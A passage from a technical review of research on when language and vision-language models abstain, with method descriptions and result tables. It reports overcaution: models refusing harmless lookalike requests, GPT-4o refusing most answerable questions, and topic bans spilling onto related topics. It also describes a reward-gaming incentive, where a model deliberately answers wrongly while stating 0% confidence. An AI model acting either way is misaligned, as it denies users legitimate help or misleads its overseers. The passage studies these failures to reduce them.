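All of these methods fix the balance between answers and abstentions during training. A more flexible model would adjust that balance to match a target in the prompt, such as "answer only if you are at least 90% confident". Prompting alone often fails to produce this adjustment, so researchers have tried to train models to make it.

An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT), chose a random target $t$ for each training question, put it in the prompt and set the penalty for a wrong answer to match it, at $t/(1-t)$. Its developers reported that the share of wrong answers hardly changed with the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) reproduces this failure and attributes it to how GRPO scales rewards.

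In the earlier group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, each wrong answer loses 1 point with a target of 50% and 9 points with a target of 90%. After division by the standard deviation, though, the abstentions have an advantage of +1.73 in both cases. The target has no effect on the advantages in any group with only two kinds of outcome, and groups with all three were rare in training. Doubling the group size to 16 did not solve the problem.

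Che and colleagues found a related effect in a model that has almost stopped answering. When a group contains at most one answer, that answer's advantage depends only on whether it is correct, not on the size of the penalty. A penalty of 4.5, meant to produce a cutoff of 82%, then has the same effect as a penalty of 1 and produces a cutoff of 50%.

He and colleagues therefore subtract the average but do not divide by the standard deviation. The abstentions in the example then have an advantage of 0.75 at the 50% target and 6.75 at the 90% target. High targets could now dominate training, so their method, RLEC, multiplies every reward by $(1-t)^b$. This does not change the cutoff, because it scales all outcomes for a target equally. The exponent $b$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, which gives the model a strong signal early and more stable updates later. With $b$ fixed at 1, the model again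 failed to distinguish targets.

Models trained with RLEC responded to the target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, Qwen3-4B's abstention rate over eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. Per 100 questions, right answers fell from roughly 55 to 41 and wrong answers from roughly 26 to 10. Models trained with ERT or TruthRL hardly changed with the target.

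Training for a target does not guarantee that the model will meet it on unfamiliar questions. The RLEC model still missed the 90% target by about 9 points, and results on individual datasets were sometimes much worse. On SimpleQA-Verified, its accuracy was an average of 38 points below the target across ten targets from 0 to 90%. RLEC made almost no difference on that dataset, since ordinary reinforcement learning for accuracy missed by 39 points, and the model would have scored better by never answering.

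### Training the confidence instead of the decision

A developer can also train the model to state its confidence instead of rewarding it for abstaining. In RLCR, the model answers every question and states its confidence, and the operator withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold. The reward gives credit for a correct answer and subtracts a penalty based on the Brier score, so the model earns more by stating its confidence accurately.

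He et al. compared RLCR with RLEC on the same benchmarks. The shortfall in the table is how far accuracy fell below the target, averaged over ten targets, with a shortfall of zero for each target the model met. The score adds credit for right answers and subtracts penalties for wrong ones, with the penalties matched to the targets. Higher scores are better.

| Model and method | Accuracy without abstaining | Average shortfall | Score |
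|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RLCR | 57.4% | 9.0 points | 0.235 |
| Qwen3-4B, RLEC | 57.4% | 1.3 points | 0.214 |
| Qwen3-30B, RLCR | 64.2% | 2.5 points | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-30B, RLEC | 64.1% | 0.1 points | 0.261 |

RLEC came closer to the targets at both model sizes, but RLCR scored better on the smaller model. On the larger model, the two methods had similar error rates at equal coverage. He and colleagues trained each version once, so small differences may be due to chance. RLCR's confidence values came only in steps of 0.1, which limits how finely an operator can set the threshold, while RLEC responded to changes of 0.01 in the target.

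Che and colleagues also recommend training confidence instead of abstention, because a model that has to answer every training question cannot learn to abstain on everything. They warn against rewarding accurate confidence alone. A model with a 30% chance of being right that states 30% scores an average of 0.79 out of a perfect 1. If it deliberately answers wrongly and states 0%, it scores 1. To remove this incentive, they give a right answer more weight than accurate confidence, whereas RLCR weights the two equally.

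In tests on Qwen2.5 1.5B, this training raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. In these tests, a small trained module read the model's confidence from its hidden states, as an abstention head does, instead of the model stating it in words.

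## Abstaining on questions about images and video

A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, has to judge whether a question can be answered from the picture it comes with. For example, "How many windows does this house have?" can be answered from one photo but not from another in which a tree hides half the wall.

He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, labelled 926 unanswerable questions about photographs by what was missing, sometimes giving a question more than one label. The relevant detail was too small or too low in resolution in 52% of the questions, and something hid it in 44%. Cropping and illegible text each affected 11%, and the object was not in the photo in 9.5%. A language model wrote the questions, so these shares don't reflect what people actually ask. The evidence can also be contradictory, such as when a caption contradicts the chart above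 it.

### Thresholds when the evidence shrinks

The first methods for images adopted the confidence threshold. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead and colleagues (2022) found that a model using thresholds on the answer's probability could answer only a very small share of questions at a low error rate, and they trained a separate selector to predict whether the answer was right. ReCoVERR (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) is designed to reduce needless abstention by looking for more evidence in the image before abstaining on an uncertain answer.

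*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested how a fixed confidence threshold performs when the model receives less evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first with 15 to 18 frames from each video and then with 6. It stated a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer.

| Frames | Wrong, no threshold | Coverage at 0.71 | Wrong at 0.71, of answers given |
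|---|---|---|---|
| 15–18 | 23.6% | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 27.4% | 53.7% | 9.3% |

With the full set of frames, the threshold withheld 105 answers. About 53 of these were right, which is about a quarter of the model's right answers. Using the threshold is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right one does good.

With fewer frames, coverage fell by 10 percentage points and the error rate among the answers given stayed the same. An operator would probably be satisfied with that, but Ortiz concludes that the model can't detect when its evidence is insufficient, because average confidence fell only from 0.832 to 0.804 when two-thirds of the frames were removed. However, a calibrated score should follow the chance of being right, not the number of frames. Accuracy without a threshold fell by only about 4 percentage points, so most of the missing frames were evidently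 not needed. A threshold of 0.71 would also have withheld his example of the failure, a wrong answer about two dogs given with a confidence of 0.70.

His results with token probabilities support the conclusion better. In a separate run, the model answered with only an option letter. When it saw frames from just the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability of its chosen option fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. These results come from one older model on one dataset. An operator whose video feed sometimes drops out would need to calibrate on damaged footage as well as good footage.

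### Judging a question and answering it anyway

A model that rarely abstains may still be able to tell when a question can't be answered from a photo. To test this, He and Chen built VAD-R, a set of 1,852 questions about unedited photographs. The test portion has 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions. They gave models each question with two different prompts. The first contained only the image and the question, and another model judged whether the reply was an answer or an abstention. The second asked whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image, and allowed only "yes" or "no".

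| Model | Unanswerable, abstained unprompted | Unanswerable, judged so when asked | Answerable, judged unanswerable when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3% | 68.0% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 96.7% | 14.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 0.0% | 60.3% | 25.8% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 9.9% |
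| Average of eight open models | 11.4% | 78.0% | 22.8% |

The two rates on unanswerable questions differ by 66.6 percentage points for the eight open models and by 78.6 points for the three closed ones.

These gaps overstate how much knowledge the models fail to use, because a model that answered "no" every time it was asked would have the largest gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 came close to doing this, rejecting most of the answerable questions too. Accuracy over both kinds of question is a fairer measure, and asking raised it from 55.7% to 77.6% for the open models and from 57.2% to 81.7% for the closed ones. Qwen3.6-27B's result is less independent than the others because He and Chen used that model to decide which unanswerable questions to keep. A person who checked 100 of the test questions found 93 labels clearly correct.

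Counting questions were the hardest for unprompted models, and none of the eleven abstained on more than 13% of the unanswerable ones.

The models' hidden states contain the same information about whether a question is answerable under both prompts. He and Chen asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B to judge whether questions were answerable and found the direction in its hidden states that best separated answerable from unanswerable ones. Applied to the hidden states from the plain question, this direction gave an AUROC of 0.900, almost as high as the 0.920 for the judging prompt. Du and Hu found the same mismatch in text models on impossible questions. He and Chen suspect that training rewards models so heavily for producing an answer that the signal doesn't affect the reply, but they do not test this.

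### Making the decision explicit

*The First to Know* (Zhao et al., 2024) trains a simple classifier on the logits of the first output token and leaves the model unchanged. Before the model writes a reply, the classifier predicts whether the question is unanswerable. If so, the system starts the reply with a fixed apology and lets the model complete it.

He and Chen's method, Rep2Act, trains the model to begin each reply with "A" for answerable or "U" for unanswerable, followed by its reasoning and then the answer or abstention. To choose the letter, the system averages two estimates of the probability that the question is answerable, using weights chosen on a validation set. One estimate comes from a small classifier that reads the hidden states of the later layers, and the other comes from the model's logits for "A" and "U". The system writes "A" if the average is at least one half.

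Fine-tuning adds three terms to the usual loss. One trains the small classifier to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Another widens the gap between the logits of the two letters:

$$\max\bigl(0,\ 1 - s\,(v_A - v_U)\bigr)$$

where $v_A$ and $v_U$ are the logits of the two letters, and $s$ is 1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one. If an answerable question has logits of 3.2 for "A" and 2.8 for "U", the letter is already right, but the loss is still 0.6 because the lead is less than 1. The third term keeps the rest of the reply consistent with the letter. It compares how probable the correct reasoning and answer are after the right letter and after the wrong one, and penalises the model if the right letter doesn't make them sufficiently more probable.

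The table compares Rep2Act with ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

| Training | Answerable questions answered | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13.3% |
| Short replies | 98.0% | 28.0% |
| Short replies with reasoning | 81.3% | 73.3% |
| Detailed replies | 92.0% | 63.3% |
| Detailed replies with reasoning | 88.0% | 65.3% |
| Rep2Act | 86.7% | 86.0% |

Rep2Act raises the share of right decisions by 30 points, but ordinary fine-tuning on detailed replies accounts for 21 of them. Compared with that simpler method, Rep2Act declines about 5 more of every 100 answerable questions and 23 more of every 100 unanswerable ones. If both kinds are equally common, this tradeoff is worthwhile at any penalty above roughly 0.23, even if all the lost answers would have been right. With neither the logit-gap term nor the consistency term, 73.0% of decisions were right. Adding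 either one raised this to about 78%, and adding both raised it to 86.3%.

Rep2Act declines 13% of the answerable questions in He and Chen's own test, although they say it does not cause excessive refusal. It lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's scores on three standard image tests by less than 0.4 points. He and Chen ran those three tests with the classifier that reads the hidden states switched off, so the results don't describe the complete system.

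On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the first-token classifier nearly matched Rep2Act, making the right decision for 87.3% of questions against 88.3%, and its AUROC was higher (0.958 against 0.938). On the 3-billion-parameter model, Rep2Act led by 87.3% to 80.7%. After a decision to abstain, the smaller model often completed the fixed apology with a false reason. When a reply counted as correct only if it gave the right answer or the right reason for abstaining, the classifier system scored 26%, below the unmodified model's 30%. An operator could avoid that problem without retraining the model by showing users a standard message instead of a generated explanation.

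Decisions to answer or abstain based on semantic entropy, which misses errors that a model makes consistently, were right for only 69.0% of the questions with the smaller model and 67.7% with the larger.

### Shortcuts in the tests

Rep2Act's advantage almost disappears on questions from other sources. Its AUROC was 0.572 on TUBench, which covers program code, geometry, tables and photographs, and 0.577 on UNK-VQA, which uses altered versions of existing pictures and questions. The first-token classifier did no better. Either the methods learned something specific to VAD-R's questions, or judging answerability is a different problem for each kind of material.

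Rep2Act, with 3 billion parameters, beats GPT-4o on TUBench by 53.3 to 52.2, a result that He and Chen emphasise. The score is the F1 for detecting unanswerable questions, averaged over four subsets. Calling every question unanswerable would score about 65, more than any model they list. Accuracy is more informative here, and GPT-4o leads on it by 66.7% to 64.9%.

Some tests also contain accidental clues to which questions are unanswerable. TUBench makes table questions unanswerable by blanking out cells. He and Chen trained a small network on image features alone, and it correctly classified 99.7% of the tables as answerable or unanswerable. Detecting a gap in the table was enough, whether or not the question depended on it. In MM-UPD, which removes the right option or substitutes unrelated ones, a network that read only the text was right 99.8% of the time on one subset and 98.1% on another.

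A model does not necessarily use such a shortcut. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which was not trained on TUBench, was right on only 55.3% of the table questions. The risk is greater for methods trained or tuned on similar items, because a detector can score well by detecting blank cells and then fail on a photo of a real form.

To keep shortcuts out of VAD-R, He and Chen trained a network to predict answerability from the question alone and discarded the questions whose answerability it predicted easily. Of 30,386 candidates, 8,357 remained before the final check against the images. Networks trained on the finished test set with only the question or only the image scored about 48%, no better than guessing. These networks were trained on only 300 questions, so a larger set might have revealed subtler cues.

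### Warnings, stated confidence and a second opinion

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) tested methods available to people who use a model through a commercial interface and can't retrain it. Its benchmark, MM-AQA, has 2,079 questions. About a quarter are exam questions in science and engineering, and the rest are about long illustrated documents. About half of the 2,079 were made unanswerable by changes such as masking part of an image, removing a page or adding a caption that contradicts the document.

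The paper compares a plain prompt with three alternatives. The first withholds any answer to which the model gives a confidence of 3 or less out of 5. The second adds a strongly worded warning about wrong answers to the prompt. In the third, a second copy of the model checks the answer and replaces it with an abstention if the evidence doesn't support it. The table shows the results for the document questions, with right answers, wrong answers and abstentions given per 100 questions. All figures except the abstention rates are calculated from the reported accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions.

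| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, plain prompt | 36.9 | 54.5 | 8.6 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, confidence threshold | 36.3 | 36.6 | 27.1 | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, warning | 35.4 | 27.3 | 37.3 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, second check | 25.3 | 13.0 | 61.7 | 42% |
| GPT-5, plain prompt | 34.5 | 64.3 | 1.2 | 1% |
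| GPT-5, confidence threshold | 33.8 | 35.0 | 31.2 | 9% |
| GPT-5, warning | 33.6 | 38.5 | 27.9 | 7% |
| GPT-5, second check | 30.6 | 26.7 | 42.7 | 21% |

A warning halved Claude's wrong answers and lost 1.5 right ones. Compared with the warning, the second check prevented another 14 wrong answers but lost another 10 right ones, so it is better for Claude only if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.7 times the credit for a right one. For GPT-5, the threshold is about 0.25. Letting the two copies argue for up to three rounds did not improve results overall.

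Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that multimodal abstention needs dedicated training rather than better prompts or more agents. In their document results, prompting seems to work better than that conclusion suggests, at least for these two models. They also stress that no system exceeded 65% on both answerable and unanswerable questions. But the highest accuracy on the answerable exam questions was 68.3%, from GPT-5 with the plain prompt, so even perfect abstention could not have raised a system far above 65% on both kinds of exam question. On the documents, Claude with the warning reached 64.6% on answerable questions and 71.2% on unanswerable ones.

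The exam questions were harder to handle. With the warning, Claude abstained on 41.7% of the unanswerable ones, up from 1.2%, while its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 60.7% to 59.7%. Sampling ten answers and abstaining unless most of them agreed did worse, catching 17.3% of the unanswerable questions and lowering accuracy on the answerable ones to 49.0%. P(True) detected 84.9% of the unanswerable questions but reduced accuracy on the answerable ones to 29.3%, less than half the original level.

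Abstention rates varied widely with how obvious the gap was. The table shows how often Claude abstained on each kind of unanswerable question when the prompt contained the warning and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Exam questions | Abstained | Document questions | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asks for something impossible | 78.5% | Evidence removed | 86.4% |
| Several answers fit | 45.8% | Evidence altered | 71.4% |
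| Image blurred, darkened or obscured | 43.3% | Question goes beyond the document | 64.8% |
| Part of the image masked or cropped | 26.2% | Contradictory text added | 37.6% |

Claude usually detected a missing page, but it tended to answer anyway when a diagram was partly masked and to choose one side when two statements conflicted. The gate described earlier, which checks whether text answers have support, also had trouble with contradictory sources. Some of the masked images may still show enough for a good guess, but the scoring counts such a guess as an error. Madhusudhan and colleagues had two models confirm that each altered question was unanswerable, and people checked a sample of 200 from each part.

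### Refusing without identifying the gap

A model can abstain more often without relying more on the image. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) compares instructions, post-training and changes to the model's activations, using 900 questions from MoHoBench, a set of visual questions that are all treated as unanswerable. It also sorts the refusals by the reason given. The table shows how often each model refused. "Fine-tuned" means supervised training on examples from the same benchmark, and DPO is a form of preference training.

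| Condition | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| Instruction before the question | 40.9% | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| Instruction after the question | 33.3% | 57.3% | 79.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 87.7% | 90.3% | 94.9% |
| DPO | 40.4% | 31.1% | 88.7% |
| Activations changed | 21.9% | 31.0% | 39.9% |

One instruction told the model to refuse if the image did not contain enough evidence. Placing this instruction after the question instead of before it lowered refusal rates by about 8 percentage points for both InternVL models and raised Qwen's by 15. The overall refusal rate can also stay nearly the same while individual replies change. An instruction to refuse only harmful requests lowered Qwen's refusal rate by 1.6 points, but it changed 6.3% of replies from answers to refusals and 7.9% from refusals to answers. The images and questions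 were the same each time, so some of these refusals depended on the wording rather than the evidence.

Fine-tuning increased refusals the most, but many of the new refusals also included an attempt to answer. Such mixed replies made up as much as 30.8% of the fine-tuned InternVL3-2B's replies. The activation method, which adds the average difference between the hidden states of refused and answered questions, had a much smaller effect, but adding a random direction of the same size did not reliably increase refusals.

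These results don't show whether the modified models do worse on answerable questions, and about a third of the 900 items are subjective or philosophical questions to which a thoughtful answer might be welcome. As a check, Suresh and colleagues asked the modified models to describe each image, and none refused. They also found no clear change in accuracy on MMMU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. But a request to describe a photo is very different from the questions the models had learned to refuse. A better check would ask about a small but visible detail. VAD-R contains such questions, and ordinary fine-tuning made the model decline between 2% and 19% of the answerable questions in that set.

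### Steering sparse features

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, also change activations, but they measure what happens to answerable questions. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a trained module that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. They looked for features that were more active when LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B correctly abstained than when it correctly answered, and for others with the opposite pattern. While the model reads the prompt, Dr. No changes the hidden state $h$ to

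$$h + g\,\alpha\,(v_A - v_C)$$

where $v_A$ is the sum of the top three abstention directions, $v_C$ is the same for answering, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The gate $g$, between 0 and 1, is larger when the abstention features are already active, which is meant to protect answerable questions.

On UNK-VQA, Dr. No raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined from 33.2% to 50.3%, but lowered the share of answerable questions it got right from 37.5% to 31.5%, a loss of about one right answer in six. With thresholds on predictive entropy, computed from the token probabilities, the model declined 49.8% of unanswerable questions and got 29.0% of answerable ones right. Steering the raw hidden state without the autoencoder led it to decline 45.2% and get 33.1% right. The harmonic mean of the two rates is 38.7 for Dr. No, only slightly above the 38.2 for this simpler version.

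With an instruction to abstain, the same model declined 93.8% of the unanswerable questions but got only 6.1% of the answerable ones right. The warning that worked well for Claude and GPT-5 on documents may therefore not work on a smaller model.

MM-UPD pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version, and the table shows how often the model handled both correctly. The threshold row gives the best of six confidence scores for each column.

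| Method | Right option missing | Options don't fit the question | Question doesn't fit the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 24.6% | 37.2% | 53.4% |
| Instruction to abstain | 37.7% | 50.5% | 52.3% |
| Best confidence threshold | 41.3% | 49.4% | 54.9% |
| Dr. No | 30.2% | 45.5% | 57.6% |
| Dr. No with instruction | 39.5% | 55.5% | 52.5% |

Used alone, Dr. No outperformed the instruction only when the question didn't fit the image, although Hasanov and colleagues write that it improves on the instruction across all three subsets. Dr. No lowered accuracy on the answerable versions by at most 1.2 points, whereas the instruction lowered it by 5 to 13 points. Adding Dr. No to the instruction beat the instruction alone on all three subsets, but the instruction's loss of accuracy on the answerable versions remained.

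Dr. No performed worst when the correct option was missing. In these cases the picture still matches the question, and the model can work out an answer that isn't listed. Dr. No's features came from examples that included this case, but they mostly respond to mismatches between the picture, the question and the options. A threshold on the chosen option's probability works better here because none of the remaining options fits well. An operator who expects several kinds of unanswerable question may therefore need more than one signal.

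## Measuring the cost in helpfulness

Developers often test an abstention method on the kind of question they designed it to decline. Such a test can miss answers that the model stops giving to other kinds of questions. R-Tuning, for example, led models to abstain on school mathematics as well as on factual questions.

### A test in four parts

An operator can measure these losses by running a system with and without the method on four sets of requests and comparing the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

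| Set | Example | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Paired answerable and unanswerable questions | A dosage question with the dog's weight, and the same question without it | Abstention that depends on the topic or wording, not on the missing fact |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | How to kill a Python process | Refusals set off by an alarming word |
| Ordinary tasks | Summarising a letter | Small losses across everyday use, including worse answers |
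| Question types absent from training | Mathematics, for a model trained to abstain on trivia | Abstention that spreads to other subjects |

A model that declines every dosage question handles one question in each pair correctly, so it scores 50%. It scores zero if a pair counts only when it handles both questions correctly.

Ordinary tasks need the largest test set because they make up most of the traffic. Suppose 9,700 of 10,000 requests are ordinary and 100 are harmless requests that look harmful. A method that refuses an extra 0.5% of the first group and an extra 20% of the second would refuse about 49 more ordinary requests and 20 more of the others. But in a test with 250 ordinary tasks, a rise of 0.5 percentage points is about one extra refusal, which could easily be chance.

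The questions for the last set should come from different sources, because held-out questions from the training dataset can share its accidental clues.

### Scale and reasoning training

AbstentionBench, a benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, tests models as their developers released them. Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises, missing details or answers that have changed since the model's training. For mathematics and science, the researchers paired existing problems with copies that omit everything before the final question.

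Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall depended much more on the type of question. It was almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions.

Training models to reason made them abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science questions, which reasoning training targets. The models often made up the missing information. Their written reasoning expressed doubt more often than their final answers did, so some of the failures happened after the model had detected a problem.

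Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy but did not improve abstention on one dataset and worsened it on another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

The cause is easier to see in the Tülu 3 models, because their developers published a version after each training stage. Abstention recall mostly rose during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then fell after reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. This fits the incentive to guess described earlier. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) calls this kind of side effect a "hallucination tax".

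Questions with missing context were an exception, because recall on them already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few such questions. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose just 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples for four small models and rewrote the replies to encourage or discourage abstention. Recall moved in the intended direction each time, and more than when they rewrote randomly chosen examples.

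Telling models when to abstain raised recall on AbstentionBench without significantly lowering precision. The models may still have given fewer useful answers, because precision can stay high while a model declines many answerable questions if it also declines many unanswerable ones. The tested models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and the language model that judged the replies agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. Newer models may do better, particularly if their developers now reward abstention during training.

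### Flawed documents

Many systems retrieve documents and ask the model to answer from them. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when the documents or the question contain a defect. They started with questions that leading models answered correctly, then had language models introduce defects of six kinds at three levels of severity. In one example, the question asks when "the company" took control of India, and the document mentions both the British and the Dutch East India Company.

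A competent model should still answer at the mildest level, but at the other two it should decline and name the right reason. The highest refusal accuracy, which counts only refusals that name the right reason, was 73.0% with one document (Claude 4 Sonnet) and 47.4% with several (DeepSeek-R1).

These scores mix two skills, as the average results across models show:

| Kind of question | Answered, one document | Right reason, one document | Answered, several documents | Right reason, several documents |
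|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, with a mild defect | 65.7% | – | 54.1% | – |
| Ambiguous | 50.1% | 31.4% | 32.4% | 37.9% |
| Contradictory sources | 12.3% | 82.7% | 44.2% | 42.2% |
| Missing information | 11.5% | 88.1% | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| False premise | 4.3% | 53.2% | 11.9% | 53.3% |
| Wrong level of detail | 5.7% | 7.6% | 52.8% | 2.7% |
| Asks for an opinion or prediction | 9.5% | 49.5% | 33.3% | 26.1% |

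When given one document, models declined 94% of the questions that asked for more detail than it contained, but they usually gave missing information as the reason, which was counted as wrong. That reply would be good enough for many users. When given several documents, however, models answered questions with missing information slightly more often than answerable ones.

Some models avoided errors by declining too often. With one document, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it refused over 60% of the answerable ones. It would probably refuse fewer answerable questions in ordinary use, because every answerable question in the test had a mild defect and the prompt listed refusal codes.

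Muhamed and colleagues conclude that neither scale nor longer reasoning improves performance. Their results support the claim about reasoning, since up to 4,096 extra reasoning tokens changed Claude 4 Sonnet's refusal accuracy by less than one point. The evidence on scale is mixed. Refusal accuracy roughly tripled between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models and rose from 5.1% to 19.3% across OLMo sizes, but it stayed below 17% for Qwen models of every size.

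The paper also describes refusal as a trainable skill because preference training improved it in OLMo models. The average gain was only 2.8 points, though, and almost all of it came from one of the four model sizes.

The two highest-scoring models were among the four that wrote and checked the test items. Muhamed and colleagues kept an item only if all four approved it, which may have given those models an advantage. In a sample, a human expert accepted 93.1% of the single-document items and 88.3% of the others.

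### Declining one topic without its neighbours

A developer may want a model to avoid one topic but still discuss related ones. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, compared five ways to do this. They used harmless topics such as rivers, so existing safety training would not affect the results. A model told to avoid rivers should also decline questions about the Nile but answer questions about oceans or bodies of water in general.

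The table shows the paper's results, averaged over the four open models on which the researchers tested all five techniques. "Related questions" are about neighbouring or broader topics that the model should discuss.

| Technique | Target topic declined | Narrower topics declined | Related questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 78% | 54% | 21% |
| Instruction with worked examples | 92% | 72% | 33% |
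| Activation steering | 87% | 61% | 14% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87% | 79% | 31% |
| Fine-tuning and preference training | 63% | 46% | 15% |

Across all models and techniques, abstention was usually above 80% on the target topic and 19% lower on average on narrower ones. No technique made models decline most of the narrower questions without also making them decline many related ones.

Vasisht and colleagues judge supervised fine-tuning to have the best balance because its rates of declining questions on narrower topics and answering related ones are closest together. But by that measure, a method with both rates at 50% would be perfectly balanced. The two rates average about 74% for both fine-tuning and steering, so the choice between them depends on whether it is worse to answer a question on a narrower topic or to decline a related one. Vasisht and colleagues also say that steering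 leads to over-refusal, although it declined the fewest related questions. Fine-tuning also had an advantage on narrower topics because its training data included questions about them.

The model can matter more than the technique. An instruction with worked examples made GPT-4o decline 99.7% of target questions and only 5.4% of related ones, but the same technique made Gemma-2 2B decline 76.7% of related questions.

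Combined topics, such as damage to rivers from nylon production, caused more over-refusal. On these topics, models trained with supervised fine-tuning declined over half of the related questions. Vasisht and colleagues did not test many output-stage methods, including confidence thresholds, abstention heads and special tokens.

### Why harmless requests look harmful to a model

Two common tests measure how often models refuse harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest includes 250 handwritten safe prompts that experts checked. OR-Bench is larger and built automatically. One language model writes requests around words associated with harm, and several others check that the requests are harmless. Its commonly used hard set has 1,319 requests. Automation makes it easier to write new items, but the checking models may make the same mistakes about what is harmless.

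Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trace over-refusal to safety training. As they trained models to refuse harmful requests, refusals of harmless lookalikes rose too. They explain this with an approximate rule for how training on one request $x$ affects another request $x'$:

$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

The left side is the change in the probability of refusing $x'$. $K$ measures how similarly changes in the model's weights affect its responses to the two requests. If $K$ is large, an update that makes the model refuse "How do I kill my neighbour?" also makes it more likely to refuse "How do I kill a Python process?" Lu and colleagues found that $K$ was high between harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes, and that ordinary safety training hardly changed it.

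Their remedy, DCR, adds a stage before standard safety training. It pushes the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless-looking requests apart at a middle layer and leaves the later layers unchanged. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column is the share of comparisons in which a language model preferred the method's replies over those from standard safety training.

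| Method | XSTest requests answered | OR-Bench requests answered | Safe replies to harmful requests | Replies preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety training | 66% | 34% | 95% | 50.0% |
| With harmless lookalikes added | 74% | 53% | 95% | 49.9% |
| Surgical, which edits activations | 93% | 71% | 93% | 35.7% |
| DCR | 93% | 71% | 94% | 45.8% |

DCR answers twice as many OR-Bench requests as standard training, with little loss of safety. Its XSTest result is weaker evidence, because DCR's first stage trains on the same 250 requests used in that test. Counting refusals alone would not reveal the drop in preferred replies. On Llama-3 8B, DCR raised the share of OR-Bench requests answered from 59% to 85%, but accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 45% to 39%.

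Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) reach a related explanation in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* by comparing gradients, the directions in which each training example pushes the model's weights. Harmful requests push in similar directions because their refusals are alike. These directions are closer to the push towards refusing harmless lookalikes than to the push towards helping with them. Repeated training on harmful requests can therefore make the model refuse the lookalikes, even when the lookalikes are labelled correctly.

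Chen and colleagues also plotted the model's internal representations and found that the two kinds of request overlapped more in later layers. The plots are weaker evidence because they reduce thousands of dimensions to a few and could hide a difference that the model still uses.

Their method, GOAL, finds the ten main directions for harmful requests and removes them from the update for each harmless lookalike:

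$$\tilde g = g - Pg$$

where $g$ is the original gradient and $Pg$ is the part that lies along those ten directions. In two dimensions, if the harmful direction is horizontal, an update of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). A second training term separates the representations of the two kinds of request, much as DCR does. Updates from harmful requests stay the same in order to preserve safety, so GOAL does not directly remove the push towards refusal that Chen and colleagues blame.

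The comparison of GOAL with other methods used three older models trained on 500 examples, including 100 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The table shows the share of held-out questions from OR-Bench's hard set that the models answered.

| Model | Unmodified | Ordinary fine-tuning | DCR | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 62% | 58% | 63% | 70% |
| Llama-2 7B | 26% | 66% | 73% | 77% |
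| Llama-2 13B | 20% | 59% | 62% | 73% |

On the Llama models, ordinary fine-tuning with harmless lookalikes produced most of the gain, which agrees with the earlier finding that contrast examples did more than a refusal token. GOAL made further gains, and its safety scores matched or exceeded those of ordinary fine-tuning on all three models. On OKTest and CoCoNot, which contributed no training examples, GOAL answered 2 to 13 percentage points more requests than ordinary fine-tuning.

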